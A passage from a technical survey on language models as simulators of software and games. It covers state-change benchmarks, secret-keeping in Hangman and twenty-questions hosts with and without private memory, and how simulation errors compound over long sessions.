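| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 | Yes | 3 of 5 | Time, verification flag |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 of 5 | All |

Six of the seven models predicted the real service's response exactly, but none predicted the state correctly. If a simulator stored the update from DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent would receive a correct response and continue, while the verification flag kept its old value. The error would appear only when a later call used that flag, and the agent would have no reason to connect it with the earlier login.

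Among samples with five changes, 73 to 90 per cent of the failed state updates from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came with an exact reply, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. *EnvSimBench* suggests that these last two may be safer choices because their errors are easier to see, but a mismatched reply is a poor warning of a wrong state. For calls that should return an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the state right every time but gave the exact reply only 15 per cent of the time. Outside a benchmark, there is also usually no real reply to compare with.

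### Is there a cliff?

Part of the drop from nearly 100 per cent to less than 25 per cent comes from the scoring, which gives an empty list of changes full marks on every call that does not change the state. A program that always returned an empty list would score 25 per cent on the whole benchmark, not far below DeepSeek-V3.2's 32.5 per cent. In the text games, GPT-4's results on the direct effects of actions fit this explanation, since it scored higher on unchanged cases only when it had to list differences. But for changes that the game made by itself, it scored higher on unchanged cases in both formats.

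However, models seem able to predict when a call will change nothing. In a separate experiment, *EnvSimBench* trained a small model only on calls that changed the state. The model still correctly predicted no change for 96 per cent of the calls that left the state as it was.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) reports a smaller gap when models have to write a full response in every case. The test uses six Python services, including a bank ledger and a rate limiter, which restricts how much a client can request in a given time. The model sees a service's source code, up to 20 recent calls with their correct responses, and one small change to the code or the stored data. It then has to predict how the changed service will respond to the next call.

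In one scenario, an edit makes the rate limiter reject requests of size 1. Some later responses change because the limiter now rejects those requests, and others change only because the rejected requests no longer add to a running count.

Copying the unaltered service's responses would be right for 75.7 per cent of all calls but for none of the calls that the alteration affects, so Zhang scored the affected calls separately. The four models tested got 54 to 62 per cent of the affected responses exactly right and 63 to 80 per cent of the others. The gap ranged from 5 to 18 points across the models. These results are only roughly comparable with those of *EnvSimBench*, because the models had to infer the current state from earlier calls and because an unaffected call can still change the state.

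#### Values that no model could know

The real service recorded the time of the `verify_otp` call to a fraction of a second. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's prediction was off by 34 seconds. The prompt didn't include the time, so the model could only have matched it by luck. Some tools also use the current time to name new records, which makes those names equally unpredictable.

Timestamps and other values created at run time, which a model cannot know, explain only a minority of the failures on samples with three or more changes. They appeared in 23 to 28 per cent of those failures. GPT-5.4, for example, failed on 202 of the 250 samples, and about 57 of those failures involved such a value. Leaving those out raises its score from 19 to about 25 per cent. Such values may also contribute to the fall in scores from one change to two, because even a simple action such as marking a task as complete can change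 a status and record the time.

They could help explain why reasoning made so little difference, since a model can't work out the clock's reading by reasoning. In Zhang's test, where the source code and the state fully determine every response, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on affected calls from 62.3 to 81.1 per cent. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

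#### Exact matching

Config Match gives a model that gets four of five fields right a zero, the same score as a model that predicts no change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes exact matching as the main measure for single steps. It suits software, where one wrong field can make a later command fail, but it gives no credit for near misses. When Zhang gave credit for each correct field in the affected responses, three of the four models gained 9 to 11 points.

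Models can recognize the next state more easily than they can write it. *R-WoM* (2025) gave models the current screen of a computer task, an action and two candidates for the next screen. The wrong candidate was the screen from the same session that most resembled the correct one. Models chose correctly more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, avoid both the clock problem and all-or-nothing scoring. They worked with business software from ServiceNow, in which updating one record can trigger a chain of rules that update others. Their benchmark, CascadeBench, leaves out timestamps, system identifiers and bookkeeping fields. Its score is

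$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted changes} \cap \text{true changes}|}{|\text{predicted changes} \cup \text{true changes}|}$$

which is 100 per cent if the two sets are identical. With the relevant rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 38 and 42 per cent. When they had to name only the fields that would change, without the new values, they scored between 58 and 62 per cent. So even with unpredictable values removed and partial credit allowed, models find changes hard to predict, and much of the difficulty lies in working out where they will occur.

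The same models scored only about 10 per cent without the rules, and 30 to 32 per cent when they could look up the rules in the running system before answering. A model that simulates a company's software from its name and a short description is closer to the 10 per cent condition than to the 40 per cent one.

#### Seven changes can be easier than five

A cliff suggests that models fail beyond a certain number of changes, but in the larger set average accuracy falls to 4 per cent at five changes and then recovers to 19 per cent at seven. *EnvSimBench* also places the cliff at three changes in one sentence and at five a few lines later.

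The kind of change explains much of this. The tool `block_dates` marks a property as unavailable for a range of dates. Blocking 1 to 10 May 2025 makes ten changes to the state, but they are identical except for the date, and six models all got them right. Changes that overwrite many fields of a single record with values from the call are also easy to predict. By contrast, the five changes in `verify_otp` affect three parts of the state, and the model has to work out each one separately.

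The last column of the larger set's table shows that scores can fall steeply without a threshold. If a model gets each change right 68 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 15 per cent. The measured scores are lower than this calculation predicts for two to six changes, but higher for seven and for ten or more. A varying mixture of easy and hard samples would produce that pattern, but a fixed limit on how many changes a model can handle would not.

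#### Errors that the scoring doesn't explain

Some failures are plain mistakes about information in the prompt. In one sample, an agent marks task T-002 as completed. The prompt gives the task's status as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the change, incorrectly citing an unfinished earlier task, and MiniMax-M2.7 wrongly reported that T-002 didn't exist.

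In another sample, the call submits three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than 11 days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, although one of the latitudes was 38.75. No rule in the prompt's source code justified any of these rejections. Real software often checks for duplicates, unfinished tasks and impossible coordinates, so the models probably relied on what such programs usually do instead of following the code.

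Models also overlook side effects. In failed samples with three or more changes, when the action should have added something to the state, such as a log entry, the models left it out 68 to 79 per cent of the time. The decline in accuracy therefore reflects the number of separate consequences a model has to derive from the code more than the number of fields that change.

### A small model trained as a simulator

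*EnvSimBench* also trained its own simulator from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. It used 6,230 training examples, about a third of which left the state unchanged, and excluded all 167 benchmark environments from the training data. The trained model scored 45.3 per cent on Config Match over the original 400 samples, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven large models. It also wrote the exact reply in 79.5 per cent of cases.

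It beat the best large model only on samples with one to four changes, by up to 10 points. It scored 2 per cent on samples with five changes and 12 per cent on those with seven to twelve, where GLM-5 scored 28 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from calls that change nothing. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on these calls from 51 to 99 per cent, which accounts for about 12 of the 16 points the model gained over its initial overall score of 29.5 per cent. On samples with three to six changes, its score rose only from 22.5 to 23.5 per cent.

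Even before training, the small model beat all seven large models on those samples, where they scored between 8.5 and 17.5 per cent. Larger models didn't reliably do better within the Qwen3.5 family either. Those with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 10.5, 11.6 and 2.0 per cent on the same samples. *EnvSimBench* concludes that simulation is a separate ability from general reasoning. But the score may also depend on something other than skill at simulation, because it is hard to see why an untrained small model would follow code better than GPT-5.4.

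Training involved a trade-off like the one in the text games. A version trained only on state-changing calls had the highest Config Match, 47.5 per cent, but never wrote the exact reply to a call that left the state unchanged. In an earlier comparison with about 5,000 examples, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered Config Match from 35.0 to 30.3 per cent.

The researchers then used their simulator in EnvScaler, a system that generates environments for training agents. The simulator replaced a group of much larger models at less than a tenth of the cost, and the number of environments that passed the quality check rose from 191 to 204. The researchers caution that the higher pass rate may be partly due to the check's resemblance to the simulator's training data.

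## State that the user must not see

In the tests of single actions, the prompt could give the model the complete state. In Hangman, the state includes a word that the player must not see. The host chooses the word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs. If a language model plays the host in a basic chat, it works from the same transcript as the player, so the transcript can't contain the word. The same problem arises when a model answers questions about an object in twenty questions, or plays a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. The secret word must not follow from anything the player can read, whereas the files in a simulated terminal usually follow from the commands in the transcript.

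### A Hangman game without a word

Suppose the board shows `_ A _ E` and, to keep the example small, only six words in the dictionary fit: CAKE, CAVE, GAME, LAKE, NAME and WAVE. The model hasn't chosen any of them. The player guesses K. "No" is a reasonable reply, because four of the words have no K. `_ A K E` is also reasonable, because it fits the other two. The game might continue like this:

| Guess | Reply | Words that still fit | Chance of this reply if the words left are equally likely |
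|---|---|---|---|
| K | No | CAVE, GAME, NAME, WAVE | 4/6 |
| M | No | CAVE, WAVE | 2/4 |
| V | `_ A V E` | CAVE, WAVE | 1 |
| C | No | WAVE | 1/2 |

Every reply fits WAVE, although the model never picked that word. If it had accepted the K, the same position would have led to CAKE or LAKE.

A player who sees only this game can't tell that the host was improvising. If the model gave each reply with the probability in the last column, the chance of the whole game would be

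$$\tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{2}{4} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

which is also the chance that an honest host would have drawn WAVE from the six words. The same is true of every other possible game. A host that improvises with exactly the right probabilities produces the same mix of games as one that draws a word at the start.

A real language model is unlikely to improvise so well, because it would have to consider every word that still fits before each reply. If it answered "no" to K, M and V, no word would fit.

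### The lamp that became a car

Shanahan and colleagues use twenty questions to explain how a chatbot plays a role. Asked to think of an object, the model makes up each answer to fit the previous ones, without committing to an object. They describe the objects that still fit as being in "superposition", and each new answer rules some of them out.

They also describe a way to check whether the model chose an object at the start. The player gives up and asks for the object, and the model names one that fits all its answers. The player then regenerates that reply. Sometimes the model names a different object that also fits. A host that had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

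*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a ten-question version for physics lessons, in which students can go back to an earlier question and ask it again. In one game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made and the player asked whether it was relatively small. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The original game continued from a "yes" and ended with a lamp. A game that continued from a "no" ended with a car, after further answers that the object wasn't fixed in place, carried people and had four wheels.

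The two different answers are weak evidence by themselves, because "relatively small" is vague and a model that had settled on a lamp might answer either way. The endings are better evidence, since a lamp doesn't carry people.

Tufino compares the game to one that the physicist John Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the people answering secretly agree not to choose a word. Each only has to make sure that some word fits all the answers so far. Teachers who tried Tufino's version often asked how the model picked its object at the beginning.

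### An impossibility argument

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, present a theorem about such hosts. It concerns public-only chat agents, whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's latest message, $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it, $y_t$ is the reply, and $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing replies.

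In a private state interactive task, the host first chooses a secret $s$ from a set $D$ and must then answer every message according to a fixed rule $\mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. In Hangman, $D$ is a dictionary, and the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in the secret word.

Baldelli and colleagues want the host to have two properties:

- Hidden-state consistency: for some fixed secret $s$, every reply is the one that the rule gives for $s$.
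- Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game settle the secret, at least one other secret still fits the conversation.

According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both. The argument can be followed with the board `_ A _ E`:

1. Six words fit the conversation so far, including CAKE and WAVE.
2. The player guesses K. If the secret is CAKE, the host must reply `_ A K E`. If it is WAVE, the host must reply "no".
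3. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent chooses its reply from the same distribution in both.
4. No distribution can always produce `_ A K E` and also always produce "no". The agent must therefore sometimes give a wrong reply for at least one of the two secrets, and choosing at random doesn't help.

The agent could avoid the problem by writing the word in the conversation, but the player would then see it.

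### A host that always picks "planet"

The theorem is false as worded, because a host whose secret word is always "planet" is a public-only agent with both properties. It checks each guess against that word, so its replies depend only on the visible conversation and always match one fixed secret. The conversation also leaves other words possible. If the player has found only the final T, for example, the word could still be "basket" or "forest".

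The argument fails because it requires the host to answer correctly both when the secret is CAKE and when it is WAVE. The definition of consistency requires only that the replies match some fixed secret, and a host that always picks "planet" never has to give answers that fit any other secret. The argument proves only that a public-only host can't be sure of answering correctly in both of two games that have different secrets but identical conversations so far.

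Such a host can still vary its word from game to game by calculating it from something visible that also varies, such as the player's opening message. But a player who knew the method could calculate the word too, and one who repeated the opening message would get the same word again. A human host, or a program with a hidden variable, can choose a different word even when two games begin identically.

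The improvising host is also consistent within a single finished game, since WAVE fits all its replies. Someone can discover that it had no fixed word only by continuing the same game in several ways and comparing the results.

Real models lie somewhere between these two hosts. They favour certain words, much as GPT-4o favoured one number. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secret words, GPT-OSS 120B most often named "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python", Qwen3 32B "elephant" and Qwen3 235B "apple". A model that favoured one word strongly enough could play consistently without any memory, but its secret would be the same in almost every game.

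### Five questions to the same host

To test whether a model hosting Hangman has one secret word, Baldelli and colleagues copied its conversations. A program explains the rules, guesses letters for the first few turns, and then makes several copies of the game. In one copy, it asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular word. It asks about five words this way, all of which fit the board and one of which is the word the model revealed. To pass, the model must confirm that word and reject the other four. It also fails if it gave the word away earlier in the game.

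The table shows the percentage of games that each model passed, out of 50 for each combination of model and memory design.

| Hangman | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Four systems that retrieve notes | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private memory, model decides when to update it | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
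| Private memory, updated after every reply | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The low scores in the first row show that these models do improvise. The theorem doesn't imply such scores, since a model could have scored 100 per cent by always choosing "planet". When they failed, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words, while GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected all five, including the one it had revealed in another copy. When the program copied the game made little difference. GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8 and 18 per cent of games without private memory when the copying took place after two, four, six or eight turns.

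The four retrieval systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) save information from a conversation and later return whatever seems relevant. In one game, Mem0 saved that the user wanted to guess H and had specified six lives. It couldn't save the secret word, because the word never appeared in the conversation.

#### A private notebook

The private working memory is a short text, hidden from the user, that the program adds to the model's prompt at every turn. It has sections for goals, facts and current notes. In one game, it contained the word "planet", its length, the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left.

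Baldelli and colleagues tried two ways of updating this text. In one, the model decides whether to change the memory. In the other, a separate call to the model after every reply receives the conversation, the reply and any reasoning behind it, and updates the memory for the next turn. Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of Hangman games with the first method and 92 per cent with the second. The model could evidently use a stored word but couldn't be relied on to manage the memory by itself.

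The table's figures are for memories that the model rewrites completely each time. Baldelli and colleagues also let it add and delete lines or make small edits. When the update was compulsory, rewriting the whole text did at least as well as these methods in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, and was two points worse in the eighth.

Keeping all the earlier reasoning also works, but it takes roughly ten times as much text. The private memory usually stayed below 100 tokens.

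#### The patient's illness

In the second task, the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness, and a program asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The other candidates are illnesses that, according to the medical dataset DDXPlus, fit the answers.

| Diagnosis | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private memory | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Four systems that retrieve notes | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
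| All earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Private memory, model decides when to update it | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Private memory, updated after every reply | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

Private memory helped less here. Qwen3 32B never passed more than 20 per cent of the games with any design, largely because it tended to name the illness during the conversation, which a private memory doesn't prevent.

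Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 50 per cent, close to the 54 per cent it reached with all its reasoning, although Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the retrieval systems do no better than a model without memory. Mem0 had no record of the illness, so something else must have raised the score. Its notes about symptoms may have led the model back to the same diagnosis, since GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B both had a strong tendency to choose sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease.

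Making up a patient's illness during the conversation can do more harm than making up a Hangman word during the game. A student might ask sensible questions and get answers that fit no single illness well, or answers that fit one illness and then a diagnosis of another. The student would probably blame their own reasoning.

### Services that keep the reasoning

Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and they can choose a secret word there. This helps only if the model receives that reasoning again at the next turn.

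On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which were running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played as if they had a secret word. The Gemini app showed a summary of the model's reasoning, where the chosen word was GALAXY. When the player guessed A, the correct reply was `_ A _ A _ _`. But the reasoning for the second turn gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A.

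When the player asked whether the word was written down anywhere, Gemini replied that it wasn't. It offered to restart and print a hash of the word, a code computed from the word that is hard to reverse. A correct hash would let the player check at the end that the word hadn't changed, but Gemini couldn't readily recover the word from it. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested recording the object in a hidden monologue or writing it in the conversation in encoded form, either of which would keep it available to the model. Encoding works only if the model can decode the word and the player doesn't try to decode it.

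Since then, several companies have begun to keep earlier reasoning by default, at least for developers using their models through an API. The table below draws on developer guides from Anthropic (*Thinking*), Google (*Thought Signatures*), DeepSeek (*Thinking Mode*), Moonshot AI (*Thinking Models*) and OpenAI (its guide to reasoning models).

| Company | Model can use reasoning from earlier turns by default | Model can't by default |
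|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models | Models before GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and later, if the developer sends the encrypted reasoning back | Earlier Gemini models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K2.7-code | Kimi K2.6 (a developer can switch it on), Kimi K2.5 (not available) |
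| DeepSeek | Conversations that involve tools | Ordinary chat |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature for the GPT-6 models, and each response from OpenAI's interface indicates whether reasoning from earlier turns was available. DeepSeek's English and Chinese guides differ on the exact condition. The English guide requires the model to have called a tool, while the Chinese guide requires only that the request offered tools. A game of Hangman played without tools meets neither condition.

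A model that receives its earlier reasoning is no longer a public-only agent. This setup is the third row of the Hangman table, where the four open models passed 82 to 98 per cent of games. Baldelli and colleagues considered it impractical because the text grows quickly, but it is now the default for many leading models. The title *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* therefore describes one way of running language models more than a limit of the models themselves.

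A model can still lose the word. Claude may skip its reasoning when a request looks simple, as "think of a word" does, and then there is no reasoning to keep. When there is, the developer's program has to send it back or use a stored conversation. Google suggests removing earlier reasoning from long conversations to save money.

Switching models in the middle of a game can have the same effect. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only from their own family. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the interface leaves it out without reporting an error. A switch can happen without the developer's involvement, for example when a service passes a conversation to another model after a refusal. The new model would then continue the game with the same board but without the hidden word.

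It is less clear whether the chat apps that most people use pass the reasoning back to the model. In a help article also titled "Preserved thinking", Anthropic tells users that Claude.ai handles the blocks of reasoning for them, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that it passes them back. A player can test any app by asking for the word and regenerating the answer several times. If the word changes, the model had not kept one, but an unchanged word may be either one the model stored or one it favours.

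### A file that nobody has opened

The transcript can also leave out details that nobody needs to keep secret, such as the rows of the example SQL database. Similarly, if a simulated terminal lists a file called `notes.txt` that no command has created or displayed, the model can make up the text when the user types `cat notes.txt`, but must then keep to it. Whether the text existed earlier makes no difference to the user, as long as it fits what the terminal has already shown.

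Earlier output may restrict what an unopened file can contain. If `ls -l` listed the file's size as 42 bytes, the text must be 42 bytes long. If a search of the file for "milk" found nothing, the text can't contain that word. If the user copied the file before opening it, the two copies must match when the user displays them, even though the transcript contained none of the file's text when the model simulated the `cp` command.

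A model running a detective game can decide the colour of the wallpaper when the player asks about it. But it should choose the murderer before it writes the first clue, and record the choice where the player can't see it, because clues written without a culprit in mind may not fit any of the suspects.

Some commands make it impossible to invent a file's contents afterwards. For example, `sha256sum notes.txt` prints a hash of the file. If the model makes up a hash before choosing the text, it can't later find a text that matches, because SHA-256 is designed to prevent that. To get both the hash and the contents right, a simulator would have to write the file first, run a program to calculate the hash, and keep the text hidden until the user opened the file.

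## How errors carry over from turn to turn

If a simulated terminal makes up a hash, the hash stays in the transcript, where it can conflict with later replies or lead to further mistakes. A bad password from a simulated password generator doesn't affect later replies, because the next request doesn't depend on it. The same error rate can therefore lead to more wrong answers from the terminal than from the generator.

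### One wrong answer or thirty-seven

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its replies, regardless of what came before. If it simulates a stateless tool, it will give one wrong answer per 100 calls on average.

Now suppose it simulates a system in which every answer depends on the whole state, and nothing ever repairs a mistake. Answer number $t$ is right only if the model has made no mistake in the first $t$ turns, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of right answers is

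$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t = 0.99 \cdot \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 62.8$$

so about 37 answers are wrong.

| 100 turns, 1% error rate | Independent calls | Every mistake is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all answers are right | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Expected wrong answers | 1 | 37.2 |
| Expected wrong answers if there is at least one mistake | 1.6 | 58.7 |

The first row is the same in both columns because a perfect run requires 100 turns without a mistake in either case. A test that records only whether the whole run was right would therefore not show the difference in the number of wrong answers. The match between 37 wrong answers and a 37 per cent chance of a perfect run is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Over 200 turns, the chance of a perfect run is 13 per cent, and the expected number of wrong answers is 2 for the stateless tool and 114 for the stateful system.

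Small improvements in accuracy matter a great deal in long sessions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of a perfect run, an accuracy of 99 per cent gives 69 steps and 99.9 per cent gives 693.

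### Mistakes that do less damage

Some tasks come close to the permanent-error case. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had language models compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls that built on one another. Each failed run had a single original error, which spread through the rest of the calculation. Most of these errors came from mishandling the state, such as skipping a step or misplacing one of the four values carried forward, and few came from arithmetic.

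In a terminal, a mistake about one file usually doesn't affect other files, and the user may never open that file again. If each later answer has a one-in-ten chance of depending on any given mistake, answer $t$ is right with probability $0.99 \times 0.999^{t-1}$, and the expected number of wrong answers in 100 turns falls from 37 to about 6.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) compared two tasks that required a model to keep track of similar amounts of information. In one, the model only had to recall stored values, while in the other, its results fed into later calculations. The model made more errors in the second task. In one 64-step run, the first mistake came at step 14. By the end, the model had failed to supply a required value 19 times and made 26 further errors by using wrong results from earlier steps.

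Later actions can also repair a mistake. If a simulator has the wrong contents for `a.txt`, the command `echo green > a.txt` makes them irrelevant. Let $w_t$ be the chance that the state is wrong after $t$ turns, and $r$ the chance that a turn repairs a wrong state. Then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-r)\,w_t + 0.01\,(1-w_t)$$

With $r = 0.1$, the chance of a wrong state levels off at about 9 per cent, and the expected number of wrong answers in 100 turns is about 8. Without repairs, the chance of a wrong state would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

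Drift in trained simulators seems closer to this milder case. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often simulated environments passed checks of their state. The pass rate for conventional language models fell from 96.1 per cent in the first five turns to 89.4 per cent after turn 25. For diffusion models, which don't have to write text from left to right, it fell from 96.8 to 91.7 per cent. If the conventional models' early mistakes had all been permanent and new ones had kept occurring at the same rate, their pass rate after turn 25 would have been roughly 70 per cent or lower.

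A contradiction can expose a mistake and prompt the model to correct it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. They corrected the error in 27 per cent of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. But these errors were within a single reply, where the model still had the original question to work from.

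An error in one turn can persist through many later turns. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number ledger records one at a time, with its reasoning mode off. After about 100 records, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's replies. This left a jump of 11 between neighbouring records in the transcript, but in all 20 runs the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the correct number, the model recovered within two steps in every run.

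In a separate experiment, irrelevant text before each record caused the model to miscount. Serval gave the reminder only once, after the first error. The model then counted correctly for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but miscounted again in 4 of those 8.

A correction also has to match the state of the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused AI agents after they had stored a wrong value, then edited the agents' histories and let another model continue. The second model got 66 per cent of the remaining items right when the history included a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51 per cent when the note contained no useful information. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had stored the correct value, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent, because the environment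 still contained the wrong one.

When a simulated terminal's state exists only in the transcript, editing the transcript also changes that state. A developer can therefore correct a simulated file by rewriting the reply that introduced the error, as long as no later reply depends on that error.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

The calculations so far assume that the model makes new mistakes at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a deliberately simple task. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

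Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without having them write out their reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

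They also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An inherited error therefore didn't count again, but accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. But as the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It may occur because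 another wrong sum is the most plausible continuation of a history full of wrong sums.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing earlier reasoning may have helped them approach each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, services that now keep earlier reasoning could make self-conditioning more likely, but the experiment didn't test that.

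Asking models to check their earlier answers did little to solve the problem. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, because the latest total contains everything needed for the next sum. This method works for few simulated terminals, since a user can open a file created a hundred commands earlier.

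Later studies support parts of this account without repeating the experiment exactly. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro conversations that already contained a wrong answer, then asked the same question. Performance fell by 38 per cent on spatial reasoning and 40 per cent on coding. In tests with smaller models, repeating the wrong answer five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14 per cent. However, these models could copy the earlier answer, whereas copying can't explain Sinha and colleagues' result because each turn of their task needed a new sum.

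*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found examples of earlier replies introducing errors into later turns, even in GPT-5.2. Leaving the model's own replies out of the transcript avoided the problem in those examples. A simulated terminal can't always leave out its earlier replies, because they may be the only record of details that the model invented.

Serval's results suggest that accuracy can also decline for other reasons. In the ledger task, the model's error rate in recognizing records it had already seen rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first half of the session to 1.1 per cent in the second. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind, but this left just five late errors on each of the two computers. Some of the late records were also harder to recognize because the model had last seen them up to 300 steps earlier.

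### A consistent but false world

A model can also make one mistake and then do everything else correctly. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses. The most common type of error specific to long sessions was a step that was correct in itself but started from a wrong earlier result.

Long and colleagues describe such a case in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At turn 17, an agent carrying a box of tissues typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`. The game doesn't support this command, so the box should have stayed in the agent's hands. A language model simulating the game accepted it, and later replies treated the box as being on the table. The simulation ended in success, but the same actions failed in the real game. (Long and colleagues' own simulator, Trace2Env, rejected the command, and the agent recovered.)

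Errors can also carry over in a simulated terminal. Suppose a user without administrator rights types `apt install tree` to install a program that draws a diagram of folders. A real machine would reject the command. If the simulator instead reports a successful installation, it may then respond to `tree` with an accurate diagram of the simulated folders. Each later reply is consistent with the earlier ones, but the session no longer matches what a real machine would do.

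A simulation is coherent if its replies do not contradict one another, and faithful if they match those of the real system. A contradiction shows that at least one reply is wrong, but a session without contradictions may still be unfaithful. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in agents as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". A more consistent model can make such errors harder to find, because it leaves fewer contradictions for a user to notice.

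Single-step tests can't show how far a simulation will depart from the real system. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat predicting one step and simulating many steps as separate levels of ability. Reinforcement learning researchers have long struggled with small prediction errors that feed into later predictions, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no existing remedy eliminates the problem.

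### Replaying the actions in the real environment

One way to test fidelity is to let an agent complete a task in the simulation, then repeat its actions in the real environment from the same starting point. If the simulation was faithful, the actions should succeed there too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, a study published at the ACL conference in 2026, used this test on four environments:

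- ALFWorld, the household game
- SciWorld, a game about simple laboratory experiments
- TextWorld, a set of text adventures
- WebShop, a shopping website with a search engine

A fifth environment, StableToolBench, consists of single calls to online tools, so it has no sessions to replay.

To train the simulators, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o act in the four real environments for up to 50 turns per session. They collected 40,000 sessions from each of the three games and 70,000 from WebShop, including failed attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the environment's next reply from the current action and the earlier actions and replies. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a description of the full starting state, which the agent couldn't see.

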